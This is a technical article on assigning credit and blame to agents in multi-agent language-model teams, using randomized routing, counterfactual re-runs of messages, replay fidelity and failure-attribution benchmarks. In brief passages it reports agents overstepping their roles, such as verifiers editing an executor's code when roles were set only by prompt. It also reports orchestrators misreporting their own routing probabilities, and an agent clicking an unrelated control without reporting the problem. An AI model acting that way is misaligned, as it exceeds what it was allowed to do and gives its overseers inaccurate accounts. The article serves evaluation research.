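A fair comparison gives both models the same mix of tasks. If half were hard and half easy, S would pass 80% and W 65%. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, because W tried only ten hard tasks and S only ten easy ones. Splitting the 200 tasks evenly would reduce the error to about 6 points. A router that separates tasks more strictly therefore leaves less evidence in its log for comparing the models.

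### How hockey analysts adjust for the job

Hockey coaches tend to send defensive players out when play restarts near their own goal, where the other team is more likely to score. A rating based only on goals would blame those players for the danger they were sent to deal with. Macdonald therefore included the starting zone in his regression:

y = β₀ + Σ β_j X_j + Σ δ_j D_j + ζ_off Z_off + ζ_def Z_def.

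Each shift gives two rows, one for each team's goals. In each row, y is that team's scoring rate, X_j is 1 if player j is on that team's side, and D_j is 1 if player j is defending against it. Z_off is 1 if the shift starts with a face-off in the attacking zone, and Z_def is 1 if it starts with one in the defending zone. The coefficients of Z_off and Z_def estimate how much the starting zone affects the scoring rate, so the players' coefficients no longer need to account for it.

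The equivalent for an AI agent is the state of the work when the agent takes over. A reviewer given only drafts that failed the public tests will take part in more failures than one given every draft.

Analysts also compare players within positions. Macdonald suggests measuring a player against a replacement at the same position. Radke and Orchard note that traditional valuations relied mostly on attacking statistics, even for defenders. They add that one position can include different jobs, since some hockey forwards are meant to score and others to stop opponents from scoring. Similarly, two AI agents may both have the role of coder while one writes new features and the other repairs old code.

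### Inferring what the coach knew

These corrections work only for factors recorded in the data. *A causality-inspired adjusted plus-minus model for player evaluation in team sports* (De Bacco, Wang and Blei, 2024) tried to correct for unrecorded factors as well. In its example, a coach uses a weaker player in easy matches to rest better players, so adjusted plus-minus would overrate the weaker player.

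They define a player's value as the effect of a substitution:

value = E[margin if the player plays and the stand-in does not] − E[margin if the stand-in plays and the player does not].

The stand-in is an imaginary player with a value of zero, and the averages cover the team's usual opponents and other players. "If the player plays" means that someone puts the player in, regardless of what the coach would have done. If the data included everything that affected both the line-up and the score, an analyst could compare the two cases under each set of circumstances and average the differences, as with the hard and easy tasks above. This requires both choices to be possible in all circumstances, because if W never gets a hard task, the log has no evidence of how W would do on one.

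When the circumstances are missing from the data, De Bacco and colleagues look for signs of them in the line-ups. They first fit a model that ignores the scores and predicts only who plays. The model gives every player and team a short list of hidden features, and a player is more likely to appear when their features match those of the opposing team. They then add the teams' features as extra columns in an adjusted plus-minus regression with a ridge penalty. These columns are meant to absorb the effect of the coach's reasons for choosing players, leaving the players' coefficients less biased.

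The method can't correct for a hidden cause that affects only one player. An injury, for example, changes both whether the player appears and how the match goes, but it leaves no pattern across the other players. The method also doesn't separate players who always appear together.

In simulated soccer seasons with known player values, the method ranked players more accurately than ordinary adjusted plus-minus unless there was little confounding. However, the simulated line-ups came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. With real data from four European leagues over three seasons, the method's rankings were closer than those of adjusted plus-minus to the expert ratings in the FIFA video game in two-thirds of cases.

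De Bacco and colleagues also predicted the last 20% of each season, when line-ups often change. Their table shows their method ahead in 17 of 22 seasons (10 of 12 in soccer and 7 of 10 in basketball), although they write that it did better in every case. The average error fell by about 0.03 goals in soccer, from roughly 1.34, and by less than 0.01 points in basketball. These gains are small, and extra columns about the teams could improve predictions without correcting any player's credit.

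### Objections to inferring hidden causes

The general method comes from Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, and statisticians have criticised it heavily. One objection is that the method can miss a hidden cause. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, give an example that applies easily to AI teams. Suppose an orchestrator uses exactly one of two agents on every hard task, and both or neither on every easy task, with all four combinations equally common. Each agent then appears in half the hard tasks and half the easy ones, and its presence is unrelated to the other's. A model of the line-ups would show no pattern, even though each line-up reveals whether the task is hard or easy. Anyone who estimated the interaction between the two agents would wrongly conclude that they work unusually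 well together.

Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object that choosing one participant may influence the choice of another. In a study of film revenue, casting Sean Connery as James Bond might affect who plays his superior, M. Wang and Blei's method would mistake that link for a hidden common cause. Orchestrators often choose agents this way, for instance when they add a reviewer because the coder is weak. In a 2019 reply to critics, which shares the main title *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei maintain that the foundations of their method are sound but don't recommend it for causes that depend on one another.

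Imai and Jiang also point out that the inferred cause is calculated from the line-up, so there may be no two different line-ups to compare under the same inferred circumstances. The sports version partly avoids this because its extra columns are the same in every match between the same two teams, while the line-ups vary. But for the same reason, it can't capture a coach's decision about one particular match. An AI version built on types of task would similarly miss an orchestrator's judgment that one database task was harder than the rest.

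Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) make the most damaging criticism for practical use in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*. They prove that the method removes the bias only as the number of participants grows without limit and each hidden cause keeps affecting more of them. Ordinary regression also removes the bias under those conditions. When they repeated the six published simulation designs, neither approach was reliably better.

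They also re-examined the film study. Both approaches credited the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears for about 200 seconds in Marvel films, with $15.5 billion of revenue. Adding each film's budget to the regression gave far more believable results.

De Bacco and colleagues reply that their method did beat regression on sports data, but acknowledge that regression can do better when there are many more games than players. AI logs usually meet that condition, with thousands of runs and perhaps a dozen agents. An engineer can also record the router's inputs and how it chose, which a hockey analyst can't do with a coach. Recording this information is a better use of effort than inferring it later.

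### Giving every model a turn in every role

The strongest remedy is to run every model in every role on the same tasks, instead of letting the router choose. Three models in three roles make 27 line-ups. Nine are enough if each model fills each role three times and every combination of models in any two roles occurs once. This smaller design assumes that a model's effect in a role doesn't depend on its teammates.

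That assumption can fail badly. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a planner writes a plan and an executor carries it out with tools. They ran all 16 pairings of four models on five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of software bugs that two of the models fixed on SWE-bench Lite.

| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes |
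|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 76.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1 | 20.2 |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with MiniMax as executor raises the team's score by 8 points if GPT-5.4 plans and lowers it by 28 if MiniMax plans. Averaged over the two partners, the replacement lowers the score by 10 points in the executor role and 38 in the planner role. A single credit score for MiniMax would not show these differences. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.1% when executing GLM-5.1's plans and 35.4% when executing GPT-5.4's.

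The value of a role also depends on the kind of task. Jiang and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with the 27-billion-parameter version, one role at a time, and averaged each change in score over the two possible partners. On MedAgentBench, which uses medical records, the larger model raised the score by 29 points as planner and 3 as executor. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company documents, it lowered the score by 6 points as planner and raised it by 34 as executor. They suggest that the medical tasks depend mainly on choosing one correct call to the records system, while the financial ones require long work with documents.

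Their largest headline gain, 44 points for GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax executing, is relative to a same-cost mixture of the two single-model teams. The gain over the best single-model team at that cost is only 8 points.

Results for individual line-ups can also be mostly noise. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 assignments of three small commercial models to the roles of planner, executor and verifier on 25 tasks. Across repeats with different random seeds, the rankings of the line-ups correlated at only 0.09 to 0.28. The paper therefore averages over the nine line-ups in which a given model filled a given role. Anthropic's model scored about 3 points higher than the others as executor, OpenAI's had the highest average as verifier, and the planners were too close to separate.

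The dependence on role is clearer in the verifiers' individual decisions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the best executor on average, approved 60% of the failing programs it judged as verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash approved 77%.

A crossed experiment can still mislead if agents don't keep to their roles. Kim and colleagues separately compared roles assigned only in the prompt with roles enforced by file permissions. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with enforcement, but the pass rates were statistically indistinguishable. Without enforcement, some of a verifier's apparent value may come from coding.

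Other experiments also support rating models and roles separately. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles. *ExRole* (2026) moved learned roles between agents and changed the order in which the agents spoke. Average behaviour differed 48 to 60 times more between roles than between agents in the same role. This measures behaviour, so it doesn't show which agent contributed more to the answers.

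Testing only a few line-ups leaves much more room for error. *Dr. MAS* (2026) kept a 7-billion-parameter model as verifier and used a 3-billion-parameter model for the search and answer roles. Performance barely changed, and the paper concludes that a strong verifier is enough. But the comparison covers only two of the eight possible line-ups. It doesn't include a small verifier with larger workers, so it can't show that the larger model matters specifically in the verifier role.

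### Randomising some of the routing

A live service can't always test every model in every role, but it can assign some tasks at random. Suppose the router normally sends hard tasks to S and easy ones to W, but on 20% of tasks a coin toss picks the model instead. Each task then has a 90% chance of going to its usual model and a 10% chance of going to the other, which on average gives the same split as in the opening example.

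If the log records these probabilities, each result can count in inverse proportion to the chance of observing it:

estimated pass rate of model m = (1/N) Σ y_i / p_i(m).

N is the number of tasks, the sum covers the tasks that went to model m, y_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p_i(m) is the probability that the task would go to m. For the two models, this gives

S: (63/0.9 + 9/0.1) / 200 = 80%

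W: (5/0.1 + 72/0.9) / 200 = 65%.

This calculation gives the same answers as before without using the labels "hard" and "easy". It uses only the probabilities, so it remains valid even if the router reacted to something nobody recorded. In a team with several roles, the log must include the probability of the whole line-up.

A program outside the language model should make the random draw. An orchestrator may report a 90% preference for S but choose S every time, which makes the true probability 100%.

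Small probabilities make the estimates noisy. In the example, each of W's passes on a hard task counts as ten, and either model's 100 runs give about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. With a probability of 1%, each pass would count as a hundred. Setting a minimum probability for every suitable model limits this problem. Doing so adds few failures in the example, where sending ten hard tasks to W causes about two more and sending ten easy ones to S prevents about one.

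### Correcting an ordinary log

If nobody randomised the routing, an analyst can estimate the probabilities from the recorded features of each task, such as its length or programming language, and use the same formula. The result is weaker evidence, because two tasks that look alike in the log may have differed in ways that affected the routing. The method also fails when the router follows a strict rule. If every task above a certain length goes to S, the log contains no long tasks done by W, so weighting can't estimate how W would have done on them.

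The simplest correction is to compare agents on tasks of similar difficulty, with difficulty measured before the tasks are assigned. Kim and colleagues divided 155 tasks into five equal groups by how well a single agent scored on them working alone. The full team beat the single agent by 15.7 points on the hardest group and by 8.8 on the next, but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the other three. Across all tasks, the team's average gain was only half a point.

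Part of that pattern may be luck. The same solo scores appear both to define the groups and to serve as the comparison, so tasks on which the single agent was unlucky would fall into the "hard" groups and make the team look better there. Using separate solo runs for the grouping and the comparison would avoid this.

Broad groups can also leave some confounding. If S gets the hardest of the hard tasks, its 70% on hard tasks still understates its ability.

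### Adjusting for too much

Adding every available column to the regression can hide an agent's contribution, because some columns record things the agent caused. Suppose that, with either planner, drafts that need no revision pass 80% of the time and drafts that need revision pass 40%. With planner P, 75% of drafts need no revision, so the team passes 70% of its tasks. With planner Q, only 25% need no revision, and the team passes 50%. The team's pass rate is 20 points higher with P, but comparing runs with the same amount of revision makes the two planners look equal, because P improves the pass rate by reducing how many drafts need revision.

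Whether to adjust for a variable can depend on which agent is being rated. It is fair to adjust for the first draft's public test results when rating the reviewer, who receives the draft afterwards, but not when rating the coder, who wrote it. Similarly, a hockey player's rating can reasonably be adjusted for the zone where a shift starts, but not for the zone where it ends, since good players help to move the puck up the ice.

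Difficulty labels need a time stamp because an orchestrator may mark a task as hard only after agent W has failed it. W's failure then counts as evidence that the task is hard, and W looks better than it is.

Many routers also try a cheap model (W) first and send its failures to a stronger one (S). Every run that ends with W is then a success. Sorting runs by the model that finished them therefore gives W a perfect record and leaves S with only the tasks that W couldn't do. Runs should instead be sorted by the model that received the task first, with W's result recorded before S takes over.

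## Valuing one message by re-running the team

A fair average over many tasks doesn't show whether a specific plan helped in a specific run. With a team of language models, an engineer can test this directly by going back to just before the planner wrote the plan, having the planner write a different one, and letting the coder and reviewer finish the task from each plan.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, developed this idea into a method called C3:

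1. Choose a message in a recorded run and keep everything that came before it.
2. Give the same agent the same context and have it write several alternative messages.
3. Insert each alternative and let the later agents finish the run several times.
4. Compare each alternative's mean score with the mean score of the others.

If alternative *j* gets c_j continuations with scores R₁, R₂ and so on, its mean score and credit are

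Q(j) = (1/c_j) Σ R_m

credit(j) = Q(j) − Σ c_k Q(k) / Σ c_k,

where the last two sums cover all the alternatives except *j*. Suppose the planner writes two plans and the software team finishes the task four times from each.

| Plan | Results | Mean score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass, pass, fail, pass | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 |
| B | fail, fail, pass, fail | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 |

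If a third plan passed twice in four attempts, A's credit would be 0.75 − (0.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.375, and the third plan's would be zero.

Eight runs are weak evidence, because a gap at least as large as the one between A and B would appear 29% of the time even if both plans had a 50% chance of passing.

To value the planner's original message, the engineer should re-run the team with that message too, instead of using its recorded score. Otherwise, in a run chosen because it failed, that failure would count against every message. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) re-ran the original actions for a similar comparison.

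The later agents also have to write new messages, because the old ones respond to the old plan. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) switched a coding agent's model partway through a run to see how quickly the log became outdated. After an early switch, only 3–8% of the remaining logged steps still matched what happened. Predictions from logged runs missed all three switches that led to a solved bug and predicted two successes that didn't happen. Those are only five cases, because the models solved very few bugs.

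### When the estimate is unbiased

C3 estimates how much better a message is than the average message the same agent would write in that context. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out, under certain conditions. The agent must write the alternatives independently and in its usual way, and the continuations must be independent of each other. The number of continuations must not depend on the results, because an engineer who re-runs a plan until it passes, for example, will overrate it.

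The remaining condition gives the paper its title. The trace so far must contain everything that affects what happens next:

P(later messages and score | inserted message, trace) = P(later messages and score | inserted message, complete state).

The teams in the paper meet this condition by design, because every prompt consists of the task, earlier messages and fixed templates, all of which are in the trace.

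The trace doesn't have to record a random component if the experimenter can draw it again from the right distribution. For example, the experimenter can re-run a test that sometimes fails at random, which adds noise but no bias. But the new draw must be consistent with the trace. If a simulated customer has already given an order number, the customer in the re-run must have the same order.

Hidden state is anything else that affects the outcome, such as a website that has changed since the run or a memory file that nobody saved. If plan A uses a web page that has since disappeared, it will fail in every continuation, and running more continuations will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Chen and colleagues advise assuming that a system has hidden state unless its operators can show otherwise.

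### How a replay can differ from the original

Replaying the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment can restore files and databases, but not always exactly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) replayed runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. At each step they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring expected differences such as timestamps. Only 70 of 94 runs matched at every step. They dropped the others, which avoids starting from a wrong state but limits the results to runs that replay cleanly.

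A replay can also pass every check and still differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and required the printed output, database changes and test results to match. An ordinary replay passed for 42 runs, and resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the difference was harmless because it came from expiry times in the printed login tokens.

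In one run that passed under both kinds of replay, the agent had logged in 20 times. The ordinary replay produced 20 different tokens, while the replay with resets produced the same token every time. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried to use the first token. It still worked in the ordinary replay, but logging out had cancelled it in the replay with resets. The list of cancelled tokens wasn't in the database they had compared. If two alternative messages led to different uses of the first token, their credit could depend on which kind of replay the experimenter chose.

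Language models add another source of error because their arithmetic rounds slightly differently when they read a stored text than when they first generated it. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how this affects credit for single tokens in mathematics answers, at points where the model was nearly undecided. In the main test, rereading the text changed the credit's sign, or moved the credit to or from zero, in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% when repeating the measurement from the model's saved internal state.

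These errors averaged out to about zero, and disappeared when Matteson used software that makes the arithmetic independent of how the server groups its requests. They should therefore matter little for averages over many messages, but more for a list of tokens whose credit exceeds a threshold. In C3, the later agents read every alternative from scratch, so rounding should mostly add noise rather than favour one alternative.

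Continuations can differ even with random sampling turned off. Gonuguntla also continued runs with the same model at a sampling temperature of zero. One model departed from its original actions in over 90% of these continuations, and another in about half. A single changed outcome is therefore poor evidence that a new message caused it.

### How well C3 ranks messages

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a two-agent team in which a Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor solves it. Both agents were copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each problem, C3 ranked four alternative plans using four continuations per plan. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with reference rankings based on 16 new continuations per plan, close to the 0.73 between two separate reference rankings.

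They also trained a critic, a model that predicts a plan's mean score from its text. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the reference, and training it on two or four times as many runs didn't close the gap. Once trained, a critic takes much less compute, because it can judge a new plan without any continuations. But this critic was a small text model that began with plans for only 400 problems, so the result doesn't rule out a much better one.

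The common type of critic that predicts a score for the situation before the agent acts can't rank the alternatives at that point, because it gives them all the same value.

The correlation of 0.69 is for ranking alternatives to one message, which is easier than finding the most important message in a run. Haiyue Zhang tested the harder task on the actions of a single agent doing simulated household chores. Each of 172 actions received a credit equal to its success rate minus the average success rate of four alternatives. Credits calculated from two separate sets of 16 continuations per action had an ordinary correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330. Only three of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero, and many were probably close to zero, where a little noise can change their order.

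Chen and colleagues also measured split-half reliability, which needs no separate reference. They ranked the alternatives once with the odd-numbered continuations and once with the even-numbered ones, then correlated the two rankings. Each test covered the team's first message, with four alternatives and four continuations of each. The last two columns below show their variances converted to standard deviations, in percentage points.

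| Team | Reliability | Spread of true pass rates | Error in a four-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.64 | 28 | 15 |
| Two agents taking two turns each | 0.46 | 18 | 13 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 16 | 18 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.16 | 12 | 19 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.15 | 10 | 20 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.01 | 5 | 22 |

The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem. Different restatements changed the pass rate by about 5 points, far too little to detect with an error of 22. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the low reliability to the small differences between messages, not to extra noise from a longer chain. They support this with a simple formula,

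expected reliability = S / (S + 2N),

where S is the variance of the alternatives' true pass rates and N is the variance of the error in a four-run mean. The formula matches all six results to within 0.04. Even if the ten-agent chain had as little noise as the two-agent chain, its reliability would be only 0.06. Matching the two-agent chain's 0.64 would take roughly 230 continuations per alternative. A later message in the same chain, such as a solver's, might be much easier to value, but the tests covered only the first.

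The noise in one credit also follows a formula. With n alternatives sharing B runs equally, and σ² as the variance of the score from one run to the next, the variance of the credit is

σ²n² / [B(n − 1)].

The measured variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times this prediction in all six teams. The formula doesn't include team size, but a larger team has more messages to value, so a fixed budget leaves fewer runs for each. With eight runs for one message, the variance is 0.50σ² for two alternatives, 0.67σ² for four and 1.14σ² for eight. Using four alternatives instead of two adds noise but gives a better chance of including a good message.

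### Deleting the message instead

A simpler test is to delete the planner's message and see how the team does. Chen and colleagues prove that the deletion changes what the later agents read in a way that ordinary runs don't.

Suppose the coder's prompt includes the planner's message word for word, and the planner never writes a blank message. Deleting the message then gives the coder a prompt that never occurs in ordinary runs, so the comparison includes the coder's reaction to having no plan at all. More runs would measure that reaction more precisely but wouldn't remove it from the credit.

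For example, suppose the planner writes plan A half the time and plan B the other half. The true pass rate is 75% with plan A, 25% with plan B, and 60% when the coder works without a plan.

| Comparison | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| With the planner's average message (50%) | +25 points | −25 points |
| With a blank message (60%) | +15 points | −35 points |

Deletion lowers both credits by 10 points, so A still beats B by 50. It never changes the order of alternatives to the same message, because it subtracts the same score from each. But it can shift the credit for the reviewer's message by a different amount, so it is an unreliable way to compare messages from different agents. Deletion measures the value of the planner sending a message at all, rather than the value of this plan over the planner's usual ones.

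The proof shows that the prompts change, but not that the scores must change. Chen and colleagues measured how much deletion shifted the credit given to the first message of a three-agent team on 150 problems. On the 52 problems where that message had most influence on the answer and the alternatives scored differently, the average shift was only 0.02. The typical size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.20, though this figure includes sampling noise. Deletion therefore caused little consistent error in this team, but could still assign the wrong credit on individual problems.

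Deletion is the right test of whether to pass a message on at all. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used it on teams in which five agents each propose an answer and an integrator reads all five. In one problem about rolling metal, all five proposed answers were wrong, but the integrator was still right in 13 of 40 attempts. When a message containing a useful formula was removed, it was right in none of 20 attempts. When a different message was removed instead, it was right in 19 of 20.

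Yang and colleagues also replaced messages with neutral text of the same length. Messages that had wrong answers but had helped in earlier runs raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with deletion and by 20.0 points compared with neutral text, so most of their benefit came from their content. In a retest of 73 such messages, the average effect was about a third of its original size, because choosing the messages that looked most helpful also selects lucky results.

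### Cost

Each continuation runs only the agents that come after the message, but valuing every message in a long chain still takes a lot of computation. With four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, a two-agent chain requires 24 new messages and a ten-agent chain requires 760. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces lists this growth as C3's main limitation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per run to trace how a coding agent's chance of success changed.

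Some messages can serve two purposes. When Chen and colleagues used C3 for training, the Actor wrote four solutions to each of two plans. The eight solutions served both as continuations of the plans and as alternatives to one another. The plans and solutions together took 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs of the team.

Another saving comes from reusing the same random numbers after both the original decision and its alternative. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the two runs can end differently by chance even when the decision makes little difference. Sharing the random numbers makes this less likely. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) found that credits had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases with shared random numbers, compared with 21.7% with independent ones. They tested the method on a single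 search agent with a fixed document collection, and it would probably help less in a team whose tools respond unpredictably.

### Which systems can meet the recording requirement

Chen and colleagues list three things to record: every tool call, including its results and side effects; the contents of any persistent memory; and every decision about which agent acts next. The experimenter must also be able to restore them. This is easy for teams that only exchange text or that search a fixed set of documents.

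*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that saved tool results aren't enough if a new message leads an agent to send a tool a different query. The re-run then needs a frozen copy of the tool itself, or a rule for answering new queries.

Coding agents can often work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. *TenonAgent* (2026) rebuilds such an environment from saved files only if each action runs in a new process and leaves nothing running in the background. Otherwise, it keeps the original open. A full snapshot can also include running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) can restore such a snapshot in milliseconds if a copy is still in memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves a browser's memory too, but warns that passing its checks doesn't prove that the restored state is identical.

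Ordinary checkpoints may save much less. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), LangGraph checkpoints contain the messages, intermediate results and pending tasks (LangGraph is a common framework for building agents). If an agent has changed an outside database, the experimenter has to restore it separately. *Planarian* (2026) tries to include the affected state of remote services in its snapshots, even when a service has no checkpoint function.

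Teams that send emails, make payments or work with people are the hardest to re-run, because nobody can undo those actions or make a person forget the first run. Their operators can test alternative messages in a simulation, but the resulting credit applies to the real team only to the extent that the simulation responds as the real world would.

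## Finding the agent that caused a failed run

An engineer with one failed run usually wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. The usual answer is the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the earlier example of the forgotten empty list, the decisive error is the planner's omission.

### Runs with no decisive error, or several

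Suppose the planner specifies the wrong date format, the coder separately makes an arithmetic mistake, and either fault alone makes the hidden tests fail. The tests still fail if only one fault is corrected, so neither fault is a but-for cause, meaning an event without which the outcome would not have happened. The run therefore has no decisive error, even though both agents made mistakes. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when it gives no credit to two interchangeable reviewers.

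Suppose the coder makes one mistake, and two reviewers read the program in turn and miss it. The program would have passed if the coder had avoided the mistake or if either reviewer had caught it, so all three agents' actions are but-for causes. The definition blames the coder because it picks the earliest cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead blames the step at which failure became inevitable, which here is the second reviewer's. Taken literally, that rule requires every possible continuation to fail, but a language model could in principle still notice almost any mistake. In practice, labellers have to judge whose job it was to catch the mistake.

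### Degrees of responsibility

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of actual causation, developed by Halpern and Judea Pearl, that can handle two independent faults. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other circumstances. If someone corrects the arithmetic mistake, the program fails with the wrong date format and passes with the right one, so the wrong format is an actual cause. The arithmetic mistake is also an actual cause, by the same argument. The full definition restricts which changes are allowed, so that unrelated events don't count as causes.

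Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each has a responsibility of 1.

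| Failed run | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The planner and coder each introduce a fatal fault | None | 1/2 each |
| The coder makes one mistake and two reviewers miss it | All three | 1 each |
| The planner and coder each introduce a fatal fault, and one reviewer could have caught both | The reviewer's approval | Reviewer 1, planner and coder 1/2 each |

These numbers add up to 1, 3 and 2, so they aren't shares of the failure. The Shapley value would divide the failure in the second row into thirds. In the last row, the reviewer has twice the responsibility of either agent that introduced a fault, because better reviewing alone would have prevented the failure. This assumes the reviewer had enough information to catch both faults.

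Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent knew. Suppose that, based on a reviewer's prompt, there is a 10% chance that the program has a fault only one check would catch, and the reviewer skips that check. The reviewer's blame is 0.1, even if the program then fails and the reviewer's responsibility for the failure is 1. This distinction matters when an agent acted sensibly on a misleading message.

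The measure also fits human judgment fairly well. In an experiment described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), it was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups. It is hard to use on a real run because someone has to know how the run would have turned out with different steps corrected. Five suspected steps give 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected steps, and the log shows the result of only one.

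### Asking a model to read the log

The easiest method is to give a language model the log and ask it to name the agent and the step that caused the failure. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this a standard test. It has 184 failed runs, each labelled with one agent and one step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, and these runs have at most ten turns. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and fixed specialists, and they average 52 turns. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) notes that in the first published results, language models named the right step in 25.5% of the CaptainAgent runs and 8.8% of the Magentic-One runs.

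The prompt caused part of the difficulty. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a reminder of the labellers' guidelines, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24%.

Missing information was another part of the problem, because the Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not what they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably for this reason. Its dataset has 220 new failures with complete inputs, prompts and settings. A model that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. The model was also given the correct answer to each task, and without that answer its step accuracy was 26.1%.

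Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the error was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later search fails, and the search is then easier to blame than the plan.

More recent scores are higher. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 failed runs of an agent that plays a text game. Without special training, the models named the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs. On AFTraj, a set of coding, mathematics and assistant tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 60.7% of 163 failures. These tests differ from Who&When, so the higher scores don't measure how much the models have improved.

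### Disagreement among human labellers

A model can also score badly because the label is doubtful. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of a correct strategy. For instance, one might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

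The experts probably disagreed more because In and colleagues deliberately gave them no common view of what a good run looks like. The labellers in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* had an explicit rule, but their first judgments still agreed less on the step (0.64) than on the agent (0.72), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When runs and found the labels uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the team had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In five, it was unclear how to divide the blame between agents. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5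 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, though both groups are small.

In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts blamed them, and compare that ranking with one built from several language model answers. Combining models from different companies worked best. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best combination scored 0.50 on the longer runs, the best single model 0.44, and random guessing 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That is plausible, but a ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with step accuracy.

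Models can also influence the labels used to test them. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), human labellers saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 before making the final decisions. The suggestions may have biased the labels towards such models' outputs.

### Training a model to find errors

A model trained to trace failures can do better than much larger models without that training. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. The training used about 2,500 failures with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *ASCon* (2026) combines information about each step with information about the agent that took it. On its main test, it identified the step that caused the failure with an average accuracy of 63.9% and the agent with 81.6%.

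Training needs far more labels than experts can provide, since In and colleagues' experts spent about 31 minutes on each long run. Researchers therefore often create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 of them. Each one replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that fail as a result. These labels are much better founded than labels made by reading a log. However, each run has one known fault by design, so the benchmark doesn't test cases like the planner and coder with independent faults.

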